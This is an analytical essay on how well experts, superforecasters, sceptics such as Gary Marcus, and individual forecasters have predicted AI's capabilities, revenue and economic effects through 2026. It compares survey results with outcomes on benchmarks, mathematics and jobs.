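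Revenue could become much better evidence of AI's economic effects within two years. If Anthropic kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would take in about $1 trillion a year by mid-2028, or 3% of American output. Customers would be unlikely to keep paying that much unless they got comparable value in return. But growth had already fallen by two-thirds in a single quarter, so this figure is a poor prediction of Anthropic's revenue, though it offers a way to test the forecast of explosive growth.

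### Why has so little changed?

In November 2026 the political commentator Richard Hanania asked why AI had changed so little. He thought people who predicted rapid improvement in AI had clearly been right, which made the lack of disruption more puzzling to him. "Where is the growth? The job loss?" he wrote. American unemployment was 4.0% that month.

People who expect explosive growth can answer that AI has improved but can't yet replace a worker. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so someone had to supervise them. In the example with fixed proportions, automating the first 20% of work raises output by at most 25%, while going from 80% to 95% multiplies it by four. Most of the growth would therefore come near the end of automation. This answer is consistent with the theory and with what the *AI 2027* team agreed to in 2025.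 It is also convenient for the forecasters, because almost no economic figure published before the jump could count against their forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer Hanania's question more easily, since they predicted fast invention and slow change. The flat share of companies reporting higher profits and the gap between coding and releases both fit their account. Programming fits it less well. AI's share of new code at Google rose from a quarter to three-quarters in about 18 months, and an industry that can change its main activity that quickly is not taking decades to adapt. They could reply that programmers are unusual because they choose their own tools, can test the results at once and seldom need a regulator's permission. Accounting and customer service would then be better tests, since workers in both fields use computers all day but have had less time to adapt.

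Acemoglu argues that AI saves a modest amount on a small share of tasks, so its effects should not be visible in national statistics. His forecast runs until 2034, but his assumption that the share of tasks is small is already the hardest part to defend.

For now, the economy looks most like the one Narayanan and Kapoor described. This supports their view less than it seems to, because someone who expects strong AGI in 2028 would also have expected ordinary growth in 2026. The forecasts diverge if agents become dependable at day-long office tasks. If productivity growth then stays near 2% for several years, inadequate AI will no longer explain it, and the likelier explanation will be slow adoption or tasks that AI can't do. If output per hour instead grows by 5% or more a year in industries that buy AI but don't make it, the forecast that change will take decades will be doubtful, even if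 growth is still far below 30%.

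## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Most researchers who answer surveys have less at stake in their forecasts than company heads, who have shares to sell, or Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team, who are known for their early dates. Superforecasters also have less at stake, and they build their reputations on accuracy. Both groups did well on jobs and economic output, but most of their members forecast AI's abilities less accurately than those with more at stake, because they expected too little progress. This suggests that self-interest is not the main cause of bad forecasts.

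Most of the evidence comes from the five exercises below. Details of the 2022 tournament are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Details of the LEAP panel are from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Details of Metaculus, a forecasting website, are from its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*.

| Exercise | Who took part | When | Subject |
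|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Researchers with papers at leading AI venues (2,778 in 2023, 1,580 in 2024) | 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024 | Dates for human-level AI and smaller milestones |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 superforecasters and subject experts | 2022 | 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics |
| LEAP | 339 experts, plus superforecasters and the public (58 and 1,022 in the second round) | Monthly since summer 2025 | AI's abilities, use and effects |
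| AI Digest survey | 421 volunteers, mostly early in AI careers | From December 2024 | Test scores, risks and revenue in 2025 |
| Metaculus | Users of the site, who have made 3.2 million predictions | Over 12 years | 22,000 questions on all subjects |

### Researchers' dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest round, gives the year by which researchers in each survey saw a 50% chance of this.

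| Survey | 50% year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The largest change came between the 2022 survey, which preceded ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey. AI Impacts also recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, so the groups surveyed were not quite the same.

All three revisions moved the date earlier. Forecasters who have used the evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would revise immediately. But three revisions would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time, and the first was tiny, so this is only weak evidence that researchers have been too cautious.

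The answers also depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked in December 2024 when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2098. Machines that outperformed people at every task could also do every occupation, so the two dates can't both be right. According to Portfolio.hu, the organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in wording probably account for part of it.

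Reporting a single year also leaves out how unsure researchers are. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives a 20% chance of full automation of labour by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

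For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published that year, and about 10% replied. The sample probably includes few people from the leading AI companies, who see new models first, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew from. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for bias in who had answered, but such checks can't reveal the views of people who were never invited.

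### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of human-level AI are all still unresolved, but some shorter-term forecasts have reached their target dates or been surpassed before them. The first two tests in the table are FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems.

| Question and forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
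|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 (2022 tournament) | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It happened | Much too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | 40% | 40.7% | Under 1 point |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Benjamin Todd) | 32% | 94% by September | At least 62 points too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 (LEAP experts) | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low |
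| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Open, but nearly reached seven months early |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Passed five months early |

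Sources report different scores on LiveCodeBench Pro because its problems change. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 33% on the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025, or five of 15. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025 but doesn't name the problem set. With 15 problems, each one is worth almost seven percentage points, so neither figure is precise. Both are well above the forecasts for the end of 2026, which were 14% from the experts and 23% from Todd.

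The 2022 tournament gives the clearest comparison between superforecasters and experts. Besides the olympiad question, it had questions about three tests of language models: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that models actually reached, while experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. When the probabilities for all four questions are multiplied together, the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence in the experts' favour if the questions were independent, but faster progress in language models raised all the scores at once. On the olympiad question alone, the experts' probability was less than four times the superforecasters'.

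On the 38 questions resolved so far, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields. Neither group consistently underestimated technological progress. Both, for example, overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

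The AI Digest respondents forecast AI test scores much more accurately, although most were junior and had volunteered through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI reports that their forecast for METR's RE-Bench was almost exactly right, while their forecasts for two other benchmarks were too low. They expected a top score of 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but the best model reached 82%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they expected 60% and the best model reached 72.6%.

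Respondents' revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for that December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so most of the error remains after the correction.

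Scores on such questions don't show who is right about the long run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of human extinction by 2100. Forecasters can agree on AI's test scores next year but disagree about what those scores mean for the economy, as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil do.

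### Why forecasts in percentage points go wrong

Todd blames part of his own error on treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

Scores can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100%. A better scale is the odds of solving a problem, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. On a hypothetical test, the odds quadruple every six months. A forecaster sees the first two scores, 2% and 8%, and expects the score to rise another six points every six months.

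| Months from the start | Score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | |
| 6 | 8% | |
| 12 | 25% | 14% |
| 18 | 57% | 20% |
| 24 | 84% | 26% |
| 30 | 95% | 32% |

The model improves at a constant rate, yet its score seems to stagnate and then leap. The forecast is 11 points too low after one year and 58 points too low after two. Near the top of the scale, the forecast is too high instead. Someone who saw the score rise from 25% to 57% and expected another 32 points would forecast 89%, but the actual score would be 84%.

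Measuring progress in odds rather than percentages still doesn't tell forecasters how fast scores will rise. Some AI Digest respondents knew that scores on an S-shaped curve often climb quickly in the middle, and so predicted about 90% on SWE-bench Verified, but the score stalled at 81%. On FrontierMath, the rise from 24% to 41% during 2025 a little more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, while the rise from 41% to 94% by September 2026 multiplied them by about 23. Much of that second rise was therefore a real acceleration rather than an effect of the percentage scale.

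### The miss in mathematics

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics around 2054, according to Todd. The question gave examples comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. If the proof is correct, AI reached the milestone 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median date.

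A median of 2054 is compatible with a small chance of success by 2026, so one early result doesn't prove that every respondent was badly wrong. But the date conflicts with the rest of the survey. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people by 2042, 12 years earlier, even though proving theorems is one of those tasks. Respondents apparently did not base the two dates on a consistent view of how AI would develop.

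LEAP's experts were less pessimistic in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Their forecasts varied widely, with 81% from the top quarter and 30% from the bottom quarter (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

Todd, who was on the panel, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. The historical record also suggested a low figure. Mathematicians have solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as the interviewer notes in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. One solution in the 25 years since the prizes began is about 4% a year, or 9% from autumn 2025 to the end of 2027. However, that rate came from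 human mathematicians, so it was weak evidence about a new kind of system that was improving quickly.

Few people expected such fast progress. The main exception Todd cites is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

The evidence for AI's results in mathematics varies a good deal in strength:

- **Olympiad problems.** Several AI systems got a perfect 42 out of 42 in July 2026. A year earlier, models had reached gold-medal level but failed the hardest problem. These problems have known solutions, so there is little doubt about the marking.
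- **Smaller open questions.** By August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers accepted. Such a checker is a program that tests whether each step follows from the last. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.
- **OpenAI's October release.** The company published 722 manuscripts, many with proofs written for the checker Lean. It warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.
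- **Navier–Stokes.** Nobody had formally validated the proof by 24 October, and Todd thought validation could take several years.
- **The Riemann hypothesis.** This unsolved Millennium problem concerns where a certain function equals zero. OpenAI's October release included a result that excludes zeros from a particular region, according to The Next Web. The hypothesis claims much more, namely that all the zeros of interest lie on a single line, so the result is not a proof of it.

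The 28-year figure depends on the Navier–Stokes result. If mathematicians find a fatal error in it, the 2054 forecast remains open, because a dozen lesser results don't amount to solving a Millennium problem. The finding that researchers' forecasts for mathematics were much too late would still have some support, since the olympiad scores and the formally checked results also came sooner than most forecasters expected.

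### Todd's comparison and Cotra's scorecard

Todd ranked experts ahead of superforecasters and the public based on a small number of questions, mostly about test scores or revenue. Anyone who assumed that the faster progress of 2024 would continue would have done well on nearly all of them, so the questions amount to far fewer than a dozen independent tests.

Todd acknowledged that two of his five formal forecasts, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low. The other three were inside the ranges he had given, or on course to be. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He did well on the 80% time horizon, for which he predicted six hours by the end of 2026 when most people expected three. Only his forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading companies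 may prove too high.

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of a 24-hour time horizon proved too cautious, made ten more predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. For each of five activities, she named a task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

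| Activity | Task with an 80% chance | By August | Task with a 20% chance | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of a new card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
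| Designing games | Make a simple story game as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make one as good as a favourite of hers | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Unclear |

She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of successes alone barely supports that. Her probabilities imply five successes out of ten by December, and a steady pace would have produced three by mid-August. AI had two clear successes and one probable one, or four if the mathematics paper counts. She thought the paper had been "beaten in spirit", because AI had done research of that standard, but others doubted that it could write the research up well enough to publish. Two AI models did much of the scoring, though she overruled one about the birthday party.

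The differences between tasks are more informative than the total. AI did best in mathematics, where a program can check the work, and worst at organising a wedding, which involves weeks of negotiation with other people. Cotra expected AI's poor reliability and judgement to cause trouble in a project of that size.

In her forecasts for 2025, she had made the opposite mistake, predicting scores that were too high on most of the tests in the AI Digest survey, though she still finished third of 421 participants. Her revenue forecast was much too low, at $17 billion, when the survey's organisers recorded about $30.5 billion. Someone who corrected for the high test scores by lowering every forecast of AI's abilities would have been further off in 2026.

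Other forecasts she made in January are open until 31 December. One is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI will reach a combined $110 billion in annualised revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion by July. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026.

### Why LEAP's median date for AGI is 2050

In April and May 2026, after a year of forecasts that had mostly proved too low, LEAP's experts still gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, and superforecasters gave 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the question's demanding definition of AGI. A system on public sale had to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the people.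 The date therefore depends on the last occupation to meet this standard, and an AI that surpassed every lawyer, programmer and accountant but fewer than 90% of teachers would not qualify.

The median of 2050 also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. Multiplying the forecast chance for each date by 80% gives the approximate chance without that condition.

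| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, so news reports that give 2050 as the panel's median without mentioning the condition make the experts sound less sceptical than they are.

The strict definition can't be the whole explanation. AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence also covers every task, apparently including physical ones, and the researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2042. LEAP's experts are a different group, with many economists and policy researchers. They also seem to expect slow progress in the near term. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median expert gave 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028.

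When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Even at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview (Naam gives four hours). Reaching eight hours from there would take less than one and a half doublings, or ten months at the old rate and under six at the faster one. Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but their date for AGI probably reflects some of the same caution that made their earlier forecasts too low.

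The panel's experts gave a 70% chance that AI's effect by 2040 would reach level 8 or higher on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The forecasters had noticed AI's progress, but most changed their minds only a little. Among those who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

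LEAP also asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario, similar to some company heads' predictions, matched reality best. The average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger reports this as a 23% chance of the scenario by 2030, but an expert who is sure that the panel will be split might give that answer without believing the scenario has any particular chance of coming true. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

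### Small early effects on jobs and GDP

Panels were right that AI's effects on the economy would be small at first. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by autumn 2026, and none had appeared. But they underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most expected it to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%, still a small part of the economy.

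The panels deserve some credit for getting this right, since people were predicting mass unemployment at the time, but the forecast was easier than the ones about test scores. National employment and output usually change slowly, which is why a rule that assumed no change beat most individuals in the 2022 tournament. The panels haven't yet shown that they can predict when such figures will start to change faster.

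Forecasters did less well on more specific social changes. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own one-year predictions, shows a similar pattern since 2018. With half marks for partly correct predictions, it scored 75% on the industry's products and behaviour but 38% each on investment and geopolitics, though it made only four predictions in each of those two categories.

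LEAP's forecasts about work will provide a better test. The median expert expects AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level when the panel began. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with a year's experience or less made up 15% of new hires in 2019 and 2023 but 7% in late 2025. Experts expect the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Such lasting weakness in one industry would hurt graduates, but it would be narrower than the collapse across all office work that Amodei described.

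### AI systems as forecasters

People who want forecasts from a source with little at stake may soon turn to AI. An AI system won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time on 5 September 2026, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate, regularly updated set of questions.

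*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within chance, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

These contests use questions that events settle within months, such as whether a state will restrict data centres. Developers can rerun an AI system on old questions, giving it only information from before a chosen date, and adjust it until it does better. They can't do that for AGI, because no past question about its arrival has an answer. An AI system that matches superforecasters over three months may therefore be no better than they are at forecasting 2040.

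## Forecasts that AI progress would stall

Survey respondents and panellists mostly expected slow progress and seldom had to explain why. Other sceptics have given technical reasons why language models would stop improving or would never acquire certain abilities. Their forecasts differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's, which allow for AI improving quickly while companies adopt it slowly. Gary Marcus, the most persistent of these sceptics, has published many predictions with dates.

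### Why models might stop improving

Marcus argued in 2022 that scaling laws are generalisations that hold only for a limited time. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him comparing them to Moore's Law. Even if the laws hold, each improvement takes more computation than the last and reduces error by less. If the exponent α is 0.05, the first tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's error from 1.00 to 0.89. The fourth cuts it only from 0.71 to 0.63 and takes 1,000 times as much computation as the first.

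Larger models also need more text. By a common rule of thumb, a developer with ten times the computing power should train on about three times as many tokens. A successor to Llama 3 trained with ten times the computing power would therefore need about 47 trillion tokens, far more than the large public copy of the web contains.

Marcus also thinks that language models imitate text without a stable model of the world. In an essay drafted in summer 2025, which he later quoted in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he pointed out that they made illegal chess moves, miscounted letters and could not judge how likely their own beliefs were to be true. He thought it absurd to expect all such problems to be solved within 24 to 36 months, or by mid-2028 at the latest. Scott Alexander had answered an earlier version of this argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, where he argued that people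 also have only messy approximations of a world model. He tried some of Marcus's test questions on a five-year-old.

In Communications of the ACM, Marcus cited a 2025 paper from Apple as further evidence. The paper found that even models trained to reason failed on puzzles that went beyond their training. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time.

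Long puzzles also illustrate an argument that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has often made. If a model has a chance *e* of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 127 moves with seven discs and 1,023 with ten. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the seven-disc puzzle 88% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle only 36% of the time.

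The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it corrected nine out of ten, it would solve the ten-disc puzzle 90% of the time. A model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69 ÷ *e* steps, so cutting the error rate *e* to a tenth lets it complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. Compounding errors therefore limit what a given model can do, but they don't stop progress while error rates keep falling.

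### The wall of late 2024

In November and December 2024, comments from people in the industry led to many reports that AI was "hitting a wall", a phrase Marcus had used in 2022. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus took these reports as confirmation. A few weeks later, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars in the idea that larger models would lead to AGI, and that pure scaling had failed to produce it.

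The reports had some basis. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024, and many users were disappointed when it came out in August 2025. The largest training runs also seem to have grown little during 2025.

METR's time horizons and FrontierMath scores kept rising quickly, so claims that AI had hit a wall were wrong if they meant that large gains were over.

Developers had found other uses for computing power. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, 200 attempts will produce about ten correct answers. A program checks the answers to find the correct ones, and training then makes the model more likely to use the reasoning that led to them. The model produces some of its own training material this way, which eases the shortage of human text.

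Developers also let models do more computation when answering a question, either by reasoning for longer or by trying several times. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one correct answer, though the user still needs a way to recognise which answer is correct.

Both methods work best where a program can check the result. At the start of 2025, Marcus had similarly predicted, with low confidence, that models would be good at tasks for which developers could create high-quality training data but only slightly better than GPT-4 at other tasks.

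The initial training on text also kept improving. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that better initial training had made the later steps easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while it learns by trial and error.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus notes that his 2022 essay was about the limits of pure scaling. Read that way, the essay was largely right, since developers did turn to other methods. Many readers took the reports of a wall to mean that AI as a whole would stall, but on this reading the essay gave no reason to expect that.

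### Marcus's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. The table covers the main ones about AI's abilities and effects.

| Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | High | Held |
| No system solves more than four of ten tasks he had set in a bet | High | Held |
| Models keep inventing facts and making errors in reasoning | High | Held, though he set no threshold |
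| Agents are unreliable except in very narrow uses | High | Mostly held; programming was the main exception |
| AI replaces less than 10% of workers and few if any radiologists | High | Held easily |
| AI models make little or no profit | High | Held, by his account |
| Companies adopt AI only tentatively | Medium | Mostly held |
| Valuations of major AI companies may start to fall | Medium | Wrong; OpenAI's rose sharply |
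| There may be no leap worthy of the name GPT-5 | Low | Disputed; GPT-5 disappointed many users but far outscored GPT-4 |

By his own count, Marcus got 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions right. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport agrees that agents disappointed and describes one that spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

The score is less impressive than it sounds because many of the predictions were easy, such as the one that copyright lawsuits would continue. Even people who expected very fast progress could have agreed with most of the list, and *AI 2027* did not forecast AGI in 2025 either. The AGI prediction does count in Marcus's favour against Musk's forecast for the same year.

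For 2026 Marcus again predicted no AGI, and doubted that many people would publicly disagree. By September, Brockman and the head of Nvidia had both done so. Marcus also predicted that home robots would remain mostly demonstrations. That seems to be holding, at least according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is also a sceptic. He says in Marcus (2026), *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. Marcus expected AI to become an issue in the American midterm elections, but the survey of public attention that the AI Futures Project follows had shown no rise by August.

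His financial forecast, that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, did worse. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, dated 13 November 2026, Marcus (2026) conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, but thought the bubble was finally bursting. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, and Anthropic's expected valuation had dropped by 25% in a few weeks. By those figures, the peak came in 2026. Anthropic's share sale still set a record later that month. Even a crash would not show that models had stopped improving, since a company can build better AI every year and lose money on it.

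### Things language models would never do

In 2022 LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because he thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down. Aschenbrenner pointed out that a year later GPT-4 could answer questions about such situations. The prediction about text was wrong, although LeCun could reply that describing how objects move is different from handling them, which robots still do badly.

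Similarly, Marcus published a list in 2020 of simple problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 later solved most of them. He then wrote a list for GPT-3, and GPT-4 solved most of that. Although a model's mistakes are good evidence of its own limits, they are poor evidence of what later models will get wrong.

AI produced original mathematics sooner than these sceptics expected. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that the problem dated from 1939 and that others had verified the result by the next morning. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accept that AI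 has solved some open problems but argue that success at individual tasks doesn't amount to general intelligence.

The complaint about reliability has held up much better. Under the formula for compounding errors, a model succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks about 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time. A model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. This is how models can improve rapidly and remain unreliable.

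### Lunt's predictions for the end of 2027

Taylor Lunt, a programmer, registered about 20 predictions in response to *AI 2027*. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* distinguishes "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, from "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes useful new connections. He believes language models have improved almost entirely at shallow thinking.

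Lunt blames the models' design. GPT-3 processes each token through 96 layers, so it can't do a calculation of more than 96 successive steps before producing the next token. For example, if you start with 27 and repeatedly halve the number when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you need 111 steps to reach 1. A model can get round the limit by writing out its working, but Lunt argues that the model loses its working memory after every token.

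That overstates the problem, because the model can still use much of what its layers computed for earlier tokens. But results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the text the model writes, so part of the bottleneck is real. Lunt admits that his predictions rest on intuition from using AI to program.

| Prediction for the end of 2027 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
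| People broadly agree that language models are reaching a plateau | Looks unlikely |
| AI produces no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident | In serious doubt because of mathematics |
| AI is not "meaningfully" self-improving | In doubt if METR is right about Anthropic |
| AI has not fully automated AI research | Holding |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | Arguable; coding activity has risen far more than releases |
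| AI has not taken many jobs outside a few fields | Holding |
| Useful humanoid robots do not emerge | Holding |
| AI can beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games | On course |

None of these predictions has been settled yet. Those that follow most directly from his theory, about a plateau and scientific breakthroughs, look most likely to fail. Those about jobs and robots are doing well, but they could come true even if he is wrong about how language models think.

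### Whether "not yet AGI" can fail

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Marcus objected that Huang had given no definition and asked whether he had a financial motive. Earlier that year Huang had used a very weak definition, under which an AI agent would count as AGI if it created a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

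Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also says AGI has arrived, using a definition the research firm had published in 2025. It accuses Marcus of moving the standard towards superintelligence. If sceptics can raise the standard whenever AI improves, their claim that AGI has not arrived can never be wrong.

Marcus can reply that he set his terms in advance. In 2022, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. He named five things AI would not do in 2029:

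- follow a film
- understand a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check

He would lose if a single system managed three.

In December 2024 Marcus agreed on a second test with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Brundage wins if a panel of judges finds that AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus also argues that many people who announce AGI have weakened the definition or never gave one.

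Marcus's forecast can therefore turn out to be wrong, but Forrester's complaint is partly justified. Only six of the ten tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts. To reach eight, AI must also do two of the other four: write Pulitzer-quality books, write an Oscar-quality screenplay, make Nobel-quality discoveries, and convert mathematical proofs. A system that could follow films, understand novels, write bug-free code and convert proofs would beat Marcus under his 2022 terms but score only four out of ten in the bet.

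On 2 September 2026, the day before Astra's release, Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. A few days later he credited Astra with one or two, according to an online summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games on which leading models had scored about 1% six months earlier. With OpenAI's own memory tools, it scored 99.9%. These results suggest that the bet's task of learning new video games may be within reach, though ARC's games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

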